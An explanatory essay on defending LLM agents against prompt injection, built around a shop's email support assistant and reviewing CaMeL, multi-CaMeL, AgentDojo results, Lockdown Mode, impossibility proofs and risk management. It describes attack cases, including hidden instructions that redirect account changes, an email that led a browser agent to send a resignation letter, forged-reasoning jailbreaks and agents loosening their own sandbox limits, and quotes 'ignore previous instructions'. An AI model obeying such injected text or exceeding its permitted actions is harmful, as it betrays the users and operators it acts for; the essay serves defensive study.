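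| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | One model per tracking message answers whether the parcel was damaged | Get his own message misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | The planner handles a customer's complaint by its label and never sees the words | Corrupt what the label stands for |
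| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The program finds the order, has the complaint summarised and sends a reply | Corrupt the summary |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the customer's words before the model writes its answer | The model turns a question into a search, then sees only the results | Ask for an unsuitable search |

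One of their case studies is a furniture shop's customer service chatbot. They suggest using the action selector and context minimisation, and having customers log in before the chatbot touches an order. The mug shop could use the action selector for its worst sink. If the assistant can only send a link to the settings page, where the customer logs in and changes the address herself, no email can make the assistant move an account. The drawback is that customers who can't log in have to wait for the clerk.

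Willison (2023) proposed the dual LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Its weakness is that a correct plan can be carried out with a wrong value. Willison's later post gives an example from the researchers who found the flaw. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the address and send the document there. But a second model reads the address from the notes, and an attacker who can write in them can make that model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

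### One email through CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a remedy for this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, ordinary code that runs the planner's program one step at a time. The interpreter tags every value in the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes two kinds of tag, one for where the value came from and one for who may read it. This is information-flow tracking, which security researchers have studied since the 1970s.

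CaMeL needs a trusted request to plan from. In a personal assistant, this comes from the user. A support desk has no trusted user, since anybody can email it, so the request has to be the shop's own standing instruction to deal with the next message. From that instruction, the planner might write:

```
mail  = read_email()
claim = reader(mail, choose from: refund, new_address, other)
order = latest_order(mail.account)

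if claim is refund:
    refund(order)
if claim is new_address:
    address = reader(mail, find an email address)
    change_address(mail.account, address)
if claim is other:
    pass_to_clerk(mail)
```

Suppose a customer emails to say that her mug arrived broken and asks for her $18 back. She includes a forwarded message that seems to come from the courier, but a thief wrote it and hid an instruction in it to move her account to his address. The email really is from her, so a check on the sender finds nothing wrong.

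1. The planner writes the program before anyone has opened the email. The thief can't add a step to it.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags its text as coming from outside.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, chooses one of the three claims. Suppose the hidden instruction works, and it chooses "new_address" instead of "refund".
4. The program follows that branch, and the reading model returns the thief's address. The interpreter tags the address as coming from outside too, because it came from the email.
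5. Before any address change, the interpreter checks the shop's policy. The policy forbids an address from outside unless the owner has confirmed it from her old one. The interpreter stops the change and writes to her, and she declines.

The customer has to ask for her refund again, but she keeps her account. If the reading model had chosen correctly, the program would have refunded $18 to her card, looking up both the amount and the card in the shop's records.

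The program would be the same for every email, so the shop could have an engineer write it by hand instead of using a planning model. The planning model is more useful in a personal assistant, where each request calls for a different program. Willison also points out that the reading model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own machine can do it, and the company that runs the planner never sees the user's mail.

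### What exactly is guaranteed

CaMeL makes two claims. The first is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define for agents as following a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Text from outside may still determine which branch of the plan the program follows, as the thief's did, but it can't add a branch. The second is that a value can't reach an action if the policy on that action rules out the value's source or its readers.

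Both claims depend on assumptions:

- The request behind the plan is one the shop really trusts.
- The shop has tagged its sources correctly, including the delivery notes and tracking messages in its own database.
- Every action passes through the interpreter, and the interpreter never loses a tag.
- The policies forbid everything the shop wants to forbid, and the code behind each action is correct.

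The list contains no assumption about how well either model resists injection, so the guarantee holds even if the reading model follows the thief's instructions every time. If the shop's supplier replaces the model, the assistant may do its job better or worse, but outside text still can't cause anything the guarantee rules out.

The assumption about policies is the hardest to meet. In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation that users have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison says he has enough trouble thinking such rules through himself, even with two decades of experience in application security. The objection is strongest for a personal assistant, whose owner would be writing rules about her own calendar and contacts. It is weaker for the shop, which has only a few actions to cover and an engineer to write and test the rules.

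When a policy can't settle a case, CaMeL prompts a person to decide, and someone who gets too many prompts may start approving all of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions. If a customer had to confirm every refund and every reply, her confirmation would soon offer little protection. She is more likely to read a request to confirm moving her account, which might come once in several years. Good policies reduce the number of actions a person must approve by letting code clear the others.

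Agents that call other agents can break the guarantee less obviously. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and then connected them. The first read a database, the second coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The first two treated an attacker's text in the database only as data. But the coordinator included a summary of that data in its request to the third agent, which trusted the whole request and sent private information to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with an untrusted source has this weakness. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately, much as a parameterised query does, and keeps the tags on the data.

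### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a related design called FIDES, counts 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo across four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The benchmark also plants attacks in the material the agent reads, so researchers can measure how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

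Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tools among several agents and tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Results varied widely by model. The attack success rate for GPT-4.1, an older model, fell from 36.1% to 0.5% and then to zero, whereas GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish immunity, since the benchmark's attacks may be too weak.

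CaMeL's result of zero successful attacks is open to the same doubt if we look only at the count, since 949 failed attacks in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4% (95% confidence interval). The better reason to trust the design is that a known mechanism explains the result. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used the handover between agents, and multi-CaMeL removes that route.

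These guarantees make agents less useful. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. A planner that can't look at a document before deciding what to do with it has to foresee every case, and stronger models are better at this.

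Those tests ran with no policies, so they show only the cost of fixing the plan in advance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured what the policies cost. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with Randori, an agent of their own whose checks are always on. They then added nine attacks to each task. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, and the table leaves those out:

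| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Turning the policies on cut the share of completed tasks from about two thirds to 37.5%. With so few tasks, the margins of error exceed 20 points, but *SecureClaw* (2026) independently tested CaMeL on all 97 ordinary tasks and found a similar result. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59.

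A set list of attacks understates what the policies are worth. In this table, they stopped very few attacks and roughly halved the useful work. Garby and colleagues explain part of this result. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that the task never calls for, such as a payment when the user wants a summary of her spending. The fixed plan is normally enough to defeat those attacks. The plan contains an action the attacker could use in only the other 47 pairs. An attacker who knew that the shop had switched its policies off would concentrate on cases like these.

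A careful designer also might not want an agent to do some of the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, another system with strict policies, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. TypeGuard's makers say that many of the tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would permit. A user who tells her agent to follow any instructions in a file lets whoever wrote the file act with her authority.

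CaMeL is also slower and more expensive to run. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simple filters, partly because the planner writes long programs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports a token overhead of 1.88 times compared with an unprotected agent, or 6.57 times with an extra check on what the agent sees. For the support assistant, the delay would hardly matter, because customers don't expect an answer to an email within seconds.

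### Lies that contain no instruction

Randori's better completion rate depends on a controlled exception called endorsement. Before the agent reads anything from outside, its planner may declare that it will treat a specific untrusted value as trusted. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the agent completed 26 of 48 tasks instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and 30 instead of 36 with another model, Qwen3.7-plus.

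Both successful attacks on Randori used an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file with a request for a payment to himself. The agent followed the user's instruction and paid the attacker. Garby and colleagues regard such attacks as outside the scope of information-flow tracking, because recognising them requires judging whether the content is suspicious. CaMeL's designers met the same case in their evaluation and placed it outside their threat model.

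The support assistant faces this problem every day. A customer can falsely claim that her mug arrived broken without giving an improper instruction or hiding any text. The shop has decided to pay small claims on the customer's word, which amounts to endorsing it. Code can guarantee that the refund is for a real order, goes to the card used for the purchase, and stays under $50, but it can't guarantee that the mug was broken.

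False content can also do harm when no money moves. If a thief's email leads the reading model to write a misleading summary, the program will pass that summary to the clerk as planned. Agents that work from a screen are even more exposed, because they choose which part of the plan to follow based on what they see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that manipulated screen content got past its strongest redundant checks. Such content can lead the agent to choose the wrong step from the plan, though it can't add a new one.

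The shop can limit this in the plan itself. It can accept the risk of a stranger choosing a branch that ends in a $50 refund, but not one that ends in an address change, so the address-change branch also has the confirmation step. This kind of guarantee limits what a wrong decision can do, though it doesn't make the assistant's decisions correct.

### Gaps in the rules, and how they close

Ordinary code has bugs, and the rules that constrain agents have had flaws too. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter failed to track a secret, one of them at the boundary between the program it was tracking and the surrounding code. Anthropic had built a rule to stop its assistant Claude from leaking data through the web addresses it opens, but in July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a way around the rule without breaking it. If Meta's account of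 the Instagram takeovers is right, ordinary code was at fault there too.

Engineers can close a gap in a deterministic safeguard for good, which is a reply to sceptics who think these safeguards are also only probably secure. Anthropic removed the permission that Paul had used, so rewording his attack cannot reopen that route. Training a model to refuse a known attack gives no such assurance, because a slightly different version may still work. The drawback of Anthropic's repair is that Claude can no longer follow links it finds on the pages it fetches.

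Garby and colleagues want to rule out a whole class of gaps in advance. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a theorem about every program in it, using software that checks each step of the proof. Take two runs of a program that differ only in a secret. Let μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) be the probabilities that an outsider sees the output x in each run. According to the theorem, there is a third set of values ω(x), adding up to no more than 1, such that for every x

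μ₀(x) ≤ ω(x) and μ₁(x) ≤ ω(x)

If both runs always finish, μ₀ and μ₁ each add up to exactly 1, so both must equal ω. The outsider then sees the same outputs with the same probabilities whatever the secret is, so they can't learn anything about it. If runs don't always finish, the secret may still affect whether they do. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't be used to leak secrets.

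The proof rules out lost tags of the kind found in CaMeL. It doesn't protect against a developer labeling a source wrongly or forgetting to add a check on an action, and endorsed text can still lead to a bad payment. New features, such as the gift cards mentioned earlier, also need their own rules.

### Lockdown Mode

In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a safeguard of this kind called Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the outgoing network requests through which an attacker could receive stolen data. It therefore restricts the part of the lethal trifecta that involves sending data out. OpenAI states on its help page, which Willison quotes, that the setting does not keep injected text out of what ChatGPT reads, and that such text can still make an answer wrong.

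Willison welcomes the setting because its limits are deterministic, so no attacker can get the model to bypass them. He also infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings lack robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI cautiously describes the design as helping to prevent data theft, so any guarantee covers only the requests the setting blocks.

Lockdown Mode is available to both free and paying users, so its main drawback is lost functionality. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, says that it "is not meant for everyone" and recommends it to people whose position, work or data puts them at higher risk. The shop could offer its customers a similar choice. A customer with $2,000 in store credit might ask the shop to refuse every address change requested by email, knowing that she would have to prove her identity some other way if she lost access to her mailbox.

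## The case for managed risk

Even if code checks every action, the shop will pay claims for some mugs that never broke, and a thief with access to a customer's mailbox can still confirm an address change. Any design that lets the assistant do its job will allow some losses like these. Managing risk means estimating how large they are and deciding whether the shop can accept them.

David C argues that because an LLM is "inherently confusable", no product will stop prompt injection, so operators should make successful attacks rarer and less harmful. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong component for it. This view is strongest when it includes the previous section's safeguards, as his version does. A shop that followed his advice would still build the confirmation step, but would also plan for losses the step doesn't prevent.

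### Four groups of measures

David C sorts the measures into awareness, design, making attacks harder, and monitoring.

Awareness comes first because some courses for developers don't cover prompt injection, though many do. The engineer who lets the support assistant issue gift cards next year has to know that any email might cause it to send one. The owner has to know too, since she bears the loss. If she believes a filter has fixed the problem, she won't budget for bad refunds or ask what happens when the filter fails.

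David C suggests designing as if the attacker had direct access to the tools. A stranger who could press the shop's refund button would be a nuisance, but one who could change the address on any account would be a disaster. Code that limits address changes is therefore worth more than any effort to keep the attacker's email away from the model.

One way to make attacks harder is to separate the email from the shop's instructions, for example with XML tags. This takes the engineer an afternoon and lowers the odds that the model follows an injected instruction. David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

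Monitoring depends on the attacker needing several attempts. A fraudster working out how to move other people's accounts will probably leave a trail of requests that the account code refused. If the shop logs the model's input, its output and every request it makes, somebody can spot him before he succeeds. But if a clerk doesn't read the log until Monday, the fraudster can keep trying all weekend. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, who wants monitoring and shutdown to work as fast as the agents do. The shop could do this with code that suspends all address changes after 20 requests in an hour.

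Fogel also warns that familiar ways of containing a program can fail with agents. In some attacks, the list of permitted commands already included the ones the attacker needed. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox. The protection a limit in code provides therefore depends on what its list permits, and the agent must not be able to edit the limit.

David C fears that if developers ignore these risks, companies will face a wave of breaches like those from SQL injection as they put language models into most of their software. Many websites already relied on SQL before most of them protected themselves against injection, and defaults improved only after a decade of breaches.

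### Raising the attacker's costs

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) takes a similar position on a browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, expects neither to be fully solved, and says the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. It aims to steadily increase the resources an attack requires.

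OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in Atlas. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacking model revises its text before trying again. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

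OpenAI's attacking model can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it may well find some attacks before criminals do. However, the post gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much harder attacks have become. OpenAI also advises users to stay logged out where they can and to give the agent narrow tasks, which limits the harm if the training fails. Lockdown Mode uses code to limit the same harm.

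### Why nobody guarantees the model itself

Developers label text by its source, and Ye and colleagues studied how these labels affect the model internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's own reasoning, and its answer. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a word. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

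In the next experiment, four models received real user messages tagged as tool output. The probe still rated the messages 76% to 88% likely to be user text, so the way the text sounded outweighed the tag.

Ye and colleagues also built an attack on this weakness. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, then act on its conclusions. The attack adds a forged passage of such reasoning to a request for forbidden content. It succeeded 61% of the time on average. When another model reworded the forgeries to keep each argument but remove the style of a model's reasoning, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones.

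The fall from 61% to 10% applies to forged reasoning and may not carry over to an ordinary command in an email. Ye and colleagues tested ordinary commands separately, in 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it, for example by announcing that the user had written it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. The models date from 2025, and the probes covered only open models of moderate size, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. The mechanism matters more for the support assistant, because a thief can write like the shop's manager whatever label the shop puts on the email.

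### What the impossibility results assume

Several papers go further and try to prove that no defence of a certain kind can be perfect. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, require that a model's decisions about tools depend only on what the outside text means. Two emails with the same meaning should get the same decision, even if one ends in a string of random characters. They argue that no defence inside the model can guarantee this, given three assumptions:

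- Outside text enters the computation that decides which action to take.
- The model has to work out where text came from, using internal representations that overlap for trusted and untrusted text.
- Training covers a finite number of the countless ways to encode the same message.

The overlap sets a floor on mistakes. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible detector errs at a rate of

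P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of representation are distributed identically to 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time.

The last step of the proof shows less than the paper claims. The theorem supports the conclusion that finite training can't guarantee a model will handle every new encoding correctly, but it doesn't follow that the model will get one wrong. A child who has practised a finite number of sums may still add every new pair correctly. In the paper's own small experiment, two models refused all five attacks.

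The theorem also does not apply to any system in which something outside the model authorises the action, as the shop's account code does. Pant and colleagues make another exception for models in which untrusted text carries a permanent mark, and they give ASIDE as an early example. But ASIDE still followed more than a quarter of the injections in its harder test, so a design can fall outside the theorem and still be easy to attack.

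*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model sees them can't have all three of these properties: it is continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and it makes every output safe. If a safe prompt is gradually changed into an unsafe one, the wrapper leaves the safe versions unchanged right up to the border. By continuity, it must also leave the prompt on the border unchanged, and that prompt is not strictly safe. Showing that clearly unsafe prompts get through requires further assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover filters that can reject a prompt outright, such as the shop's filter, which can discard an email.

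A filter that does reject prompts can still miss harmful ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes hiding a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a known amount of computing to open. A model that spends long enough can open the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and uses a model contrived to solve them. It also concerns harmful content in general, so for the shop it is mainly a warning against relying on a filter much weaker than the model it protects.

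*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) has the result closest to the shop's trouble. It describes two situations that look the same to an agent. In one, an email makes a true claim and the agent should act on it. In the other, an attacker has written the same email and the claim is false. The agent must therefore act with the same probability p in both. It falls for the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so reducing either mistake increases the other.

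Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such a pair of situations always exists. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify. The shop can look up the order and the card, but it can't inspect the mug.

When the shop can't check a claim, it can still choose the response with the lower expected cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of claims for an $18 mug are false and that refusing an honest customer loses $40 of future business. Paying every claim costs an average of 5% of $18, or $0.90, in false refunds, while refusing every claim costs 95% of $40, or $38, so the shop should pay. Suppose also that 5% of the people who say they have lost their old mailbox are thieves, that a takeover costs $400, and that sending an honest customer to the clerk costs $10. Agreeing to every request costs an average of 5% of $400, or $20, while refusing costs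 95% of $10, or $9.50, so the assistant should refuse.

Proofs can also favour the defender if the safeguard sits outside the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for an agent that permanently loses the tools an injection could misuse as soon as it reads untrusted text. The proof covers attacks that each inject a single call on a schedule fixed in advance, however the model behaves in response. It excludes a model that inspects a secret to decide when to obey. A support assistant under this rule would lose its refund tool on opening the first email, so it could draft replies but not issue refunds.

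### Security by degrees before AI

The computer security field treated security as a matter of degree long before language models existed. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book. It sorted systems into seven classes, from D, for systems that failed the requirements for any higher class, to A1, which required a formally verified design. A higher class meant better evidence that the system enforced its security rules, but no class guaranteed that nobody could break in.

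Evaluations were slow and expensive, and a product could be out of date before it was rated. In 1994 a commission reporting to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence urged the government to replace risk avoidance with risk management, which meant matching protection to the threat and to the value of the assets.

In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), Butler Lampson argued that practical security balances the cost of protection against the risk of loss, which is the probability of a loss times the cost of recovering from it. When protection costs more than the risk it removes, accepting the loss makes sense. Most house locks, for example, are easy to defeat, but burglary is rare enough that few households pay for better ones.

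Even cryptographers, who come closest to proving systems secure, treat security as a matter of degree. In his Turing Award lecture, Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, gave three laws of security. The first is that absolutely secure systems do not exist, and the third is that attackers usually bypass cryptography rather than break it. A thief does the same when he gives up on attacking an LLM assistant and writes to a clerk instead.

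Cryptographers can quantify degrees of security. They define an attacker's advantage as how much better the attacker does than blind guessing, and they bound it for a given amount of computing. An attacker who tries a trillion keys a second for a year against a cipher with a 128-bit key will test about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. The chance of finding the right one is therefore about one in 10¹⁹. This figure assumes that the cipher has no shortcut, which nobody has proved, although researchers have looked for one in the standard ciphers for decades.

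LLM security has almost nothing like this, so a vendor who calls an LLM product highly secure usually can't put a number on the claim, as a cryptographer usually can. Pant and colleagues give a bound of the same form, in which the best detector's error depends on the attacker's computing budget. But nobody knows how to calculate the quantity in it for a real model, and they expect, but have not shown, that errors rise with the budget. The shop can measure how many of a thousand test emails get past its filter, but it can't generalize from that to every email a fraudster could write with a week's effort.

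### The arithmetic of layers

If each safeguard is imperfect, it makes sense to use several. Pant and colleagues describe how this worked against buffer overflows, in which an attacker enters data that the computer then runs as code. Engineers added checks for overwritten memory in 1998, randomised where programs sit in memory, marked some memory as non-executable from 2003, and moved to languages that prevent the error. Attackers found ways around several of these defences, but over about three decades the combination made attacks much harder.

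How much a second layer adds depends on which attacks it stops. Suppose the shop's filter misses 10% of malicious emails, and the model, tested without the filter, obeys 10% of them. An attack succeeds if both fail:

P(both fail) = P(filter misses) × P(model obeys, given that the filter missed)

If the failures are independent, the last term is still 10% and the product is 1%. If the emails that fool the filter also tend to fool the model, the term is larger:

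| Share of the filter's misses that the model obeys | Malicious emails that succeed | Per 1,000 sent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 30% | 3% | 30 |
| 55% | 5.5% | 55 |
| 100% (same weakness) | 10% | 100 |

In the last row, the second layer adds nothing, although each layer still passes its own test with 90%.

Failures can coincide even when neither layer affects the other. Suppose nine in ten malicious emails copy old wording from a forum, and each layer fails on 2% of them. The rest are carefully written, and each layer fails on 82% of those. Suppose also that the two layers fail independently within each kind of email. Each layer then fails on 10% of malicious emails overall, but both fail together on 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% found by multiplying their overall failure rates. A fraudster who sends only carefully written emails gets 67% of them past both layers.

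Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian provide some evidence that real layers share weaknesses. They wrote thousands of business emails in pairs that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The emails contained none of the usual phrases of an injection. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a classifier for detecting injections, could barely distinguish the emails in each pair, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, also did badly. When the user had asked only for a summary, it replied to 88.2% of the emails with the false claim, compared with 54.0% for the model it was built from.

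The classifiers and the model were tested separately, so the results don't show how often one email defeats both. SecAlign also replied to 85.1% of the emails that lacked the false claim, which suggests that it was too ready to send anything. Still, the results fit Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's explanation that both defences learned to recognise the wording of known attacks, so an attacker who avoids that wording gets past both.

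The shop should next add a layer that fails for a different reason than its current filter. Neither confirmation from the old address nor an hourly limit on address changes depends on how persuasive the email is. The confirmation fails when a thief controls the mailbox or the code has a bug. A second filter trained on the same collection of attacks could score better in a test than either of these, yet protect the shop less if it misses the same attacks as the first filter.

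### Parker's objection: nobody can measure the risk

Donn Parker, who studied computer crime for decades, rejected this approach in *Risks of Risk-Based Security* (2007). To manage a risk, an organisation has to estimate how often an attack will happen and what it will cost, and Parker argued that it can't do either well. The frequency depends on the plans of unknown people who adapt to the defences, victims keep their losses quiet, and serious incidents are too rare to yield statistics. If nothing happens after a company buys a safeguard, it can't tell whether the safeguard worked or nobody attacked. He recommended that organisations instead follow good practice, comply with the law, and buy the security their business needs to operate.

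His objection applies even more strongly to the support assistant. The shop has no loss history for it, and the supplier may replace the model before one builds up. The shop can measure how often the model follows instructions in a set of test emails, which Parker's companies could not do as cheaply with their staff. But these tests don't measure how many fraudsters will write or how skilled they will be. Good practice is also harder to copy when the tools are this new.

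But the owner can often make a decision without a full estimate. If the confirmation step takes $2,000 of an engineer's time and a takeover costs $400, the step pays for itself once it has prevented five takeovers, so she doesn't need to know whether it would prevent 20 or 200. She can also limit a loss without knowing how likely it is. If code caps automatic refunds at $300 a day, false claims made through the assistant can cost her at most $300 a day, however many fraudsters write.

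Neither reply helps much with a loss that is rare and has no upper limit, such as the theft of every customer's records. Nobody can estimate how often that happens from a few years of one shop's history, and a tenfold error would change the decision. Parker is right about such cases, and the shop would do better to make the loss impossible by letting the assistant fetch only one customer's record at a time.

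### Rehberger's objection: a quiet year looks like safety

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher known for finding prompt injections in commercial products, argues in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) that after accepting a risk, companies come to rely on model output they know to be unreliable. He says they also mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Willison (2025) shares this worry and wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes serious economic harm in a case that makes headlines.

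The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on its booster rockets after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Schneier (2016) applied the idea to computer security in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, using the example of a Gulfstream jet that crashed in 2014 after its pilots had repeatedly ignored checklists and warning signs.

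A quiet period can be weak evidence that the risk is low. If takeovers through the support assistant average two a year and happen independently, the chance of a year with none is e⁻², or about 14%. Even at an average of three a year, the chance is 5%. But takeovers aren't independent, because a fraudster who finds wording that works will use it on his whole list, so a year with none so far could end with 50 in one night.

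Safeguards can weaken unnoticed more easily under managed risk than under a guarantee. Someone has to delete a check from the account code to break a guarantee, and a second engineer will see the change. Under managed risk, small changes can add up without anyone deciding to accept more risk overall. For example, a business owner raises the refund limit to $75 after a good quarter, and after another she drops the confirmation for regular customers because they find it annoying.

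The logs David C recommends can give better evidence than a count of disasters. If the account code refused 300 attempts to move other people's accounts last year and none succeeded, the owner has learned something about her defences, which she would not have if nobody had tried. Before a quiet year reassures her, she can also write down what would make her switch off address changes, such as one confirmed takeover or a test email that gets past the confirmation step.

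## The case for comparison with human workers

One argument holds that the shop's assistant is secure enough if it does no worse than the clerk who used to answer the email. Some customers lied to the clerk too. She refunded them for mugs that had never broken, and she may occasionally have transferred a customer's account to a thief who told a convincing story. The owner accepted these losses. Rejecting the assistant because fraudsters can mislead it would mean going back to a clerk with the same weakness.

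The comparison also gets around part of Parker's objection that nobody can estimate how many attacks will come. Suppose N fraudulent emails arrive in a year, each succeeds with probability p, and each success costs c, so the expected loss is N × p × c. If the same emails would arrive whoever answers them, N cancels out:

loss with assistant ÷ loss with clerk = (p₁ × c₁) ÷ (p₂ × c₂)

where p₁ and c₁ belong to the assistant and p₂ and c₂ to the clerk. If the assistant falls for half as many emails and its mistakes cost the same, it halves the loss, whether the shop receives 50 fraudulent emails or 5,000. This stops working if the assistant attracts more fraud than the clerk did.

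### Attacks that read like office mail

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the most developed argument for the comparison. Early attackers could add a direct instruction to a Wikipedia article, and a model that read the page would often follow it. As models got better at ignoring such commands, attackers started trying to deceive them the way con artists deceive people.

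In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT by email. The email opened with pleasantries, mentioned restructuring materials from a recent meeting and listed a few plausible tasks. It then stated that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to send an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. That rate covers only one email and one request, so it is little help in estimating today's risk. But the email contains no odd command for a filter to catch. OpenAI reports that filters usually miss attacks like this because spotting them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

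OpenAI therefore proposes to manage the problem the way companies manage staff who deal with the public. A support worker acts for an employer while outsiders try to mislead him. A customer may threaten him or falsely claim that a refund never arrived. The employer gives him rules but expects some outsiders to succeed, so software limits how much he can refund and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI holds that a support agent, "human or AI", needs such limits, and it advises designers to ask what controls a person in the same position should have.

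The word "should" matters because, if the clerk can move any account on her own authority, copying her position exactly would copy a bad design.

### Which controls carry over

Some of the clerk's safeguards work on anyone who does her job. Others depend on her being a person:

| Safeguard | With the clerk | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Refund cap | The payment code rejects anything above her limit | The same code rejects the same refund |
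| Second approval | A colleague reviews large refunds | A person reviews them; a second copy of the model might believe the same lie |
| Call-back | She phones the number on file before moving an account | Code contacts the owner at the old address or number, whatever the email says |
| Log | The owner can see what she did, and she knows it | The owner can see what it did, but this doesn't deter it |
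| Fear of dismissal | She takes care with large sums | Nothing comparable |
| Memory | She notices a customer's third broken mug this month | It notices only if the software supplies the earlier claims |
| Unease | She stops and asks the owner | It may refer the case to her, but the attacker's wording can affect whether it does |

Caps, second approvals and call-backs carry over well because they don't rely on the worker's judgement. The call-back may even become more reliable, because code can't skip the phone call the way a hurried clerk can. The shop can also replace some of the clerk's memory with a rule that sends any customer's third claim in 90 days to a person.

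Fear of dismissal is harder to replace, although it doesn't always help the shop. A clerk who fears a complaint may pay an angry customer to make him leave. A clerk could also take a bribe, which has no obvious equivalent for the assistant.

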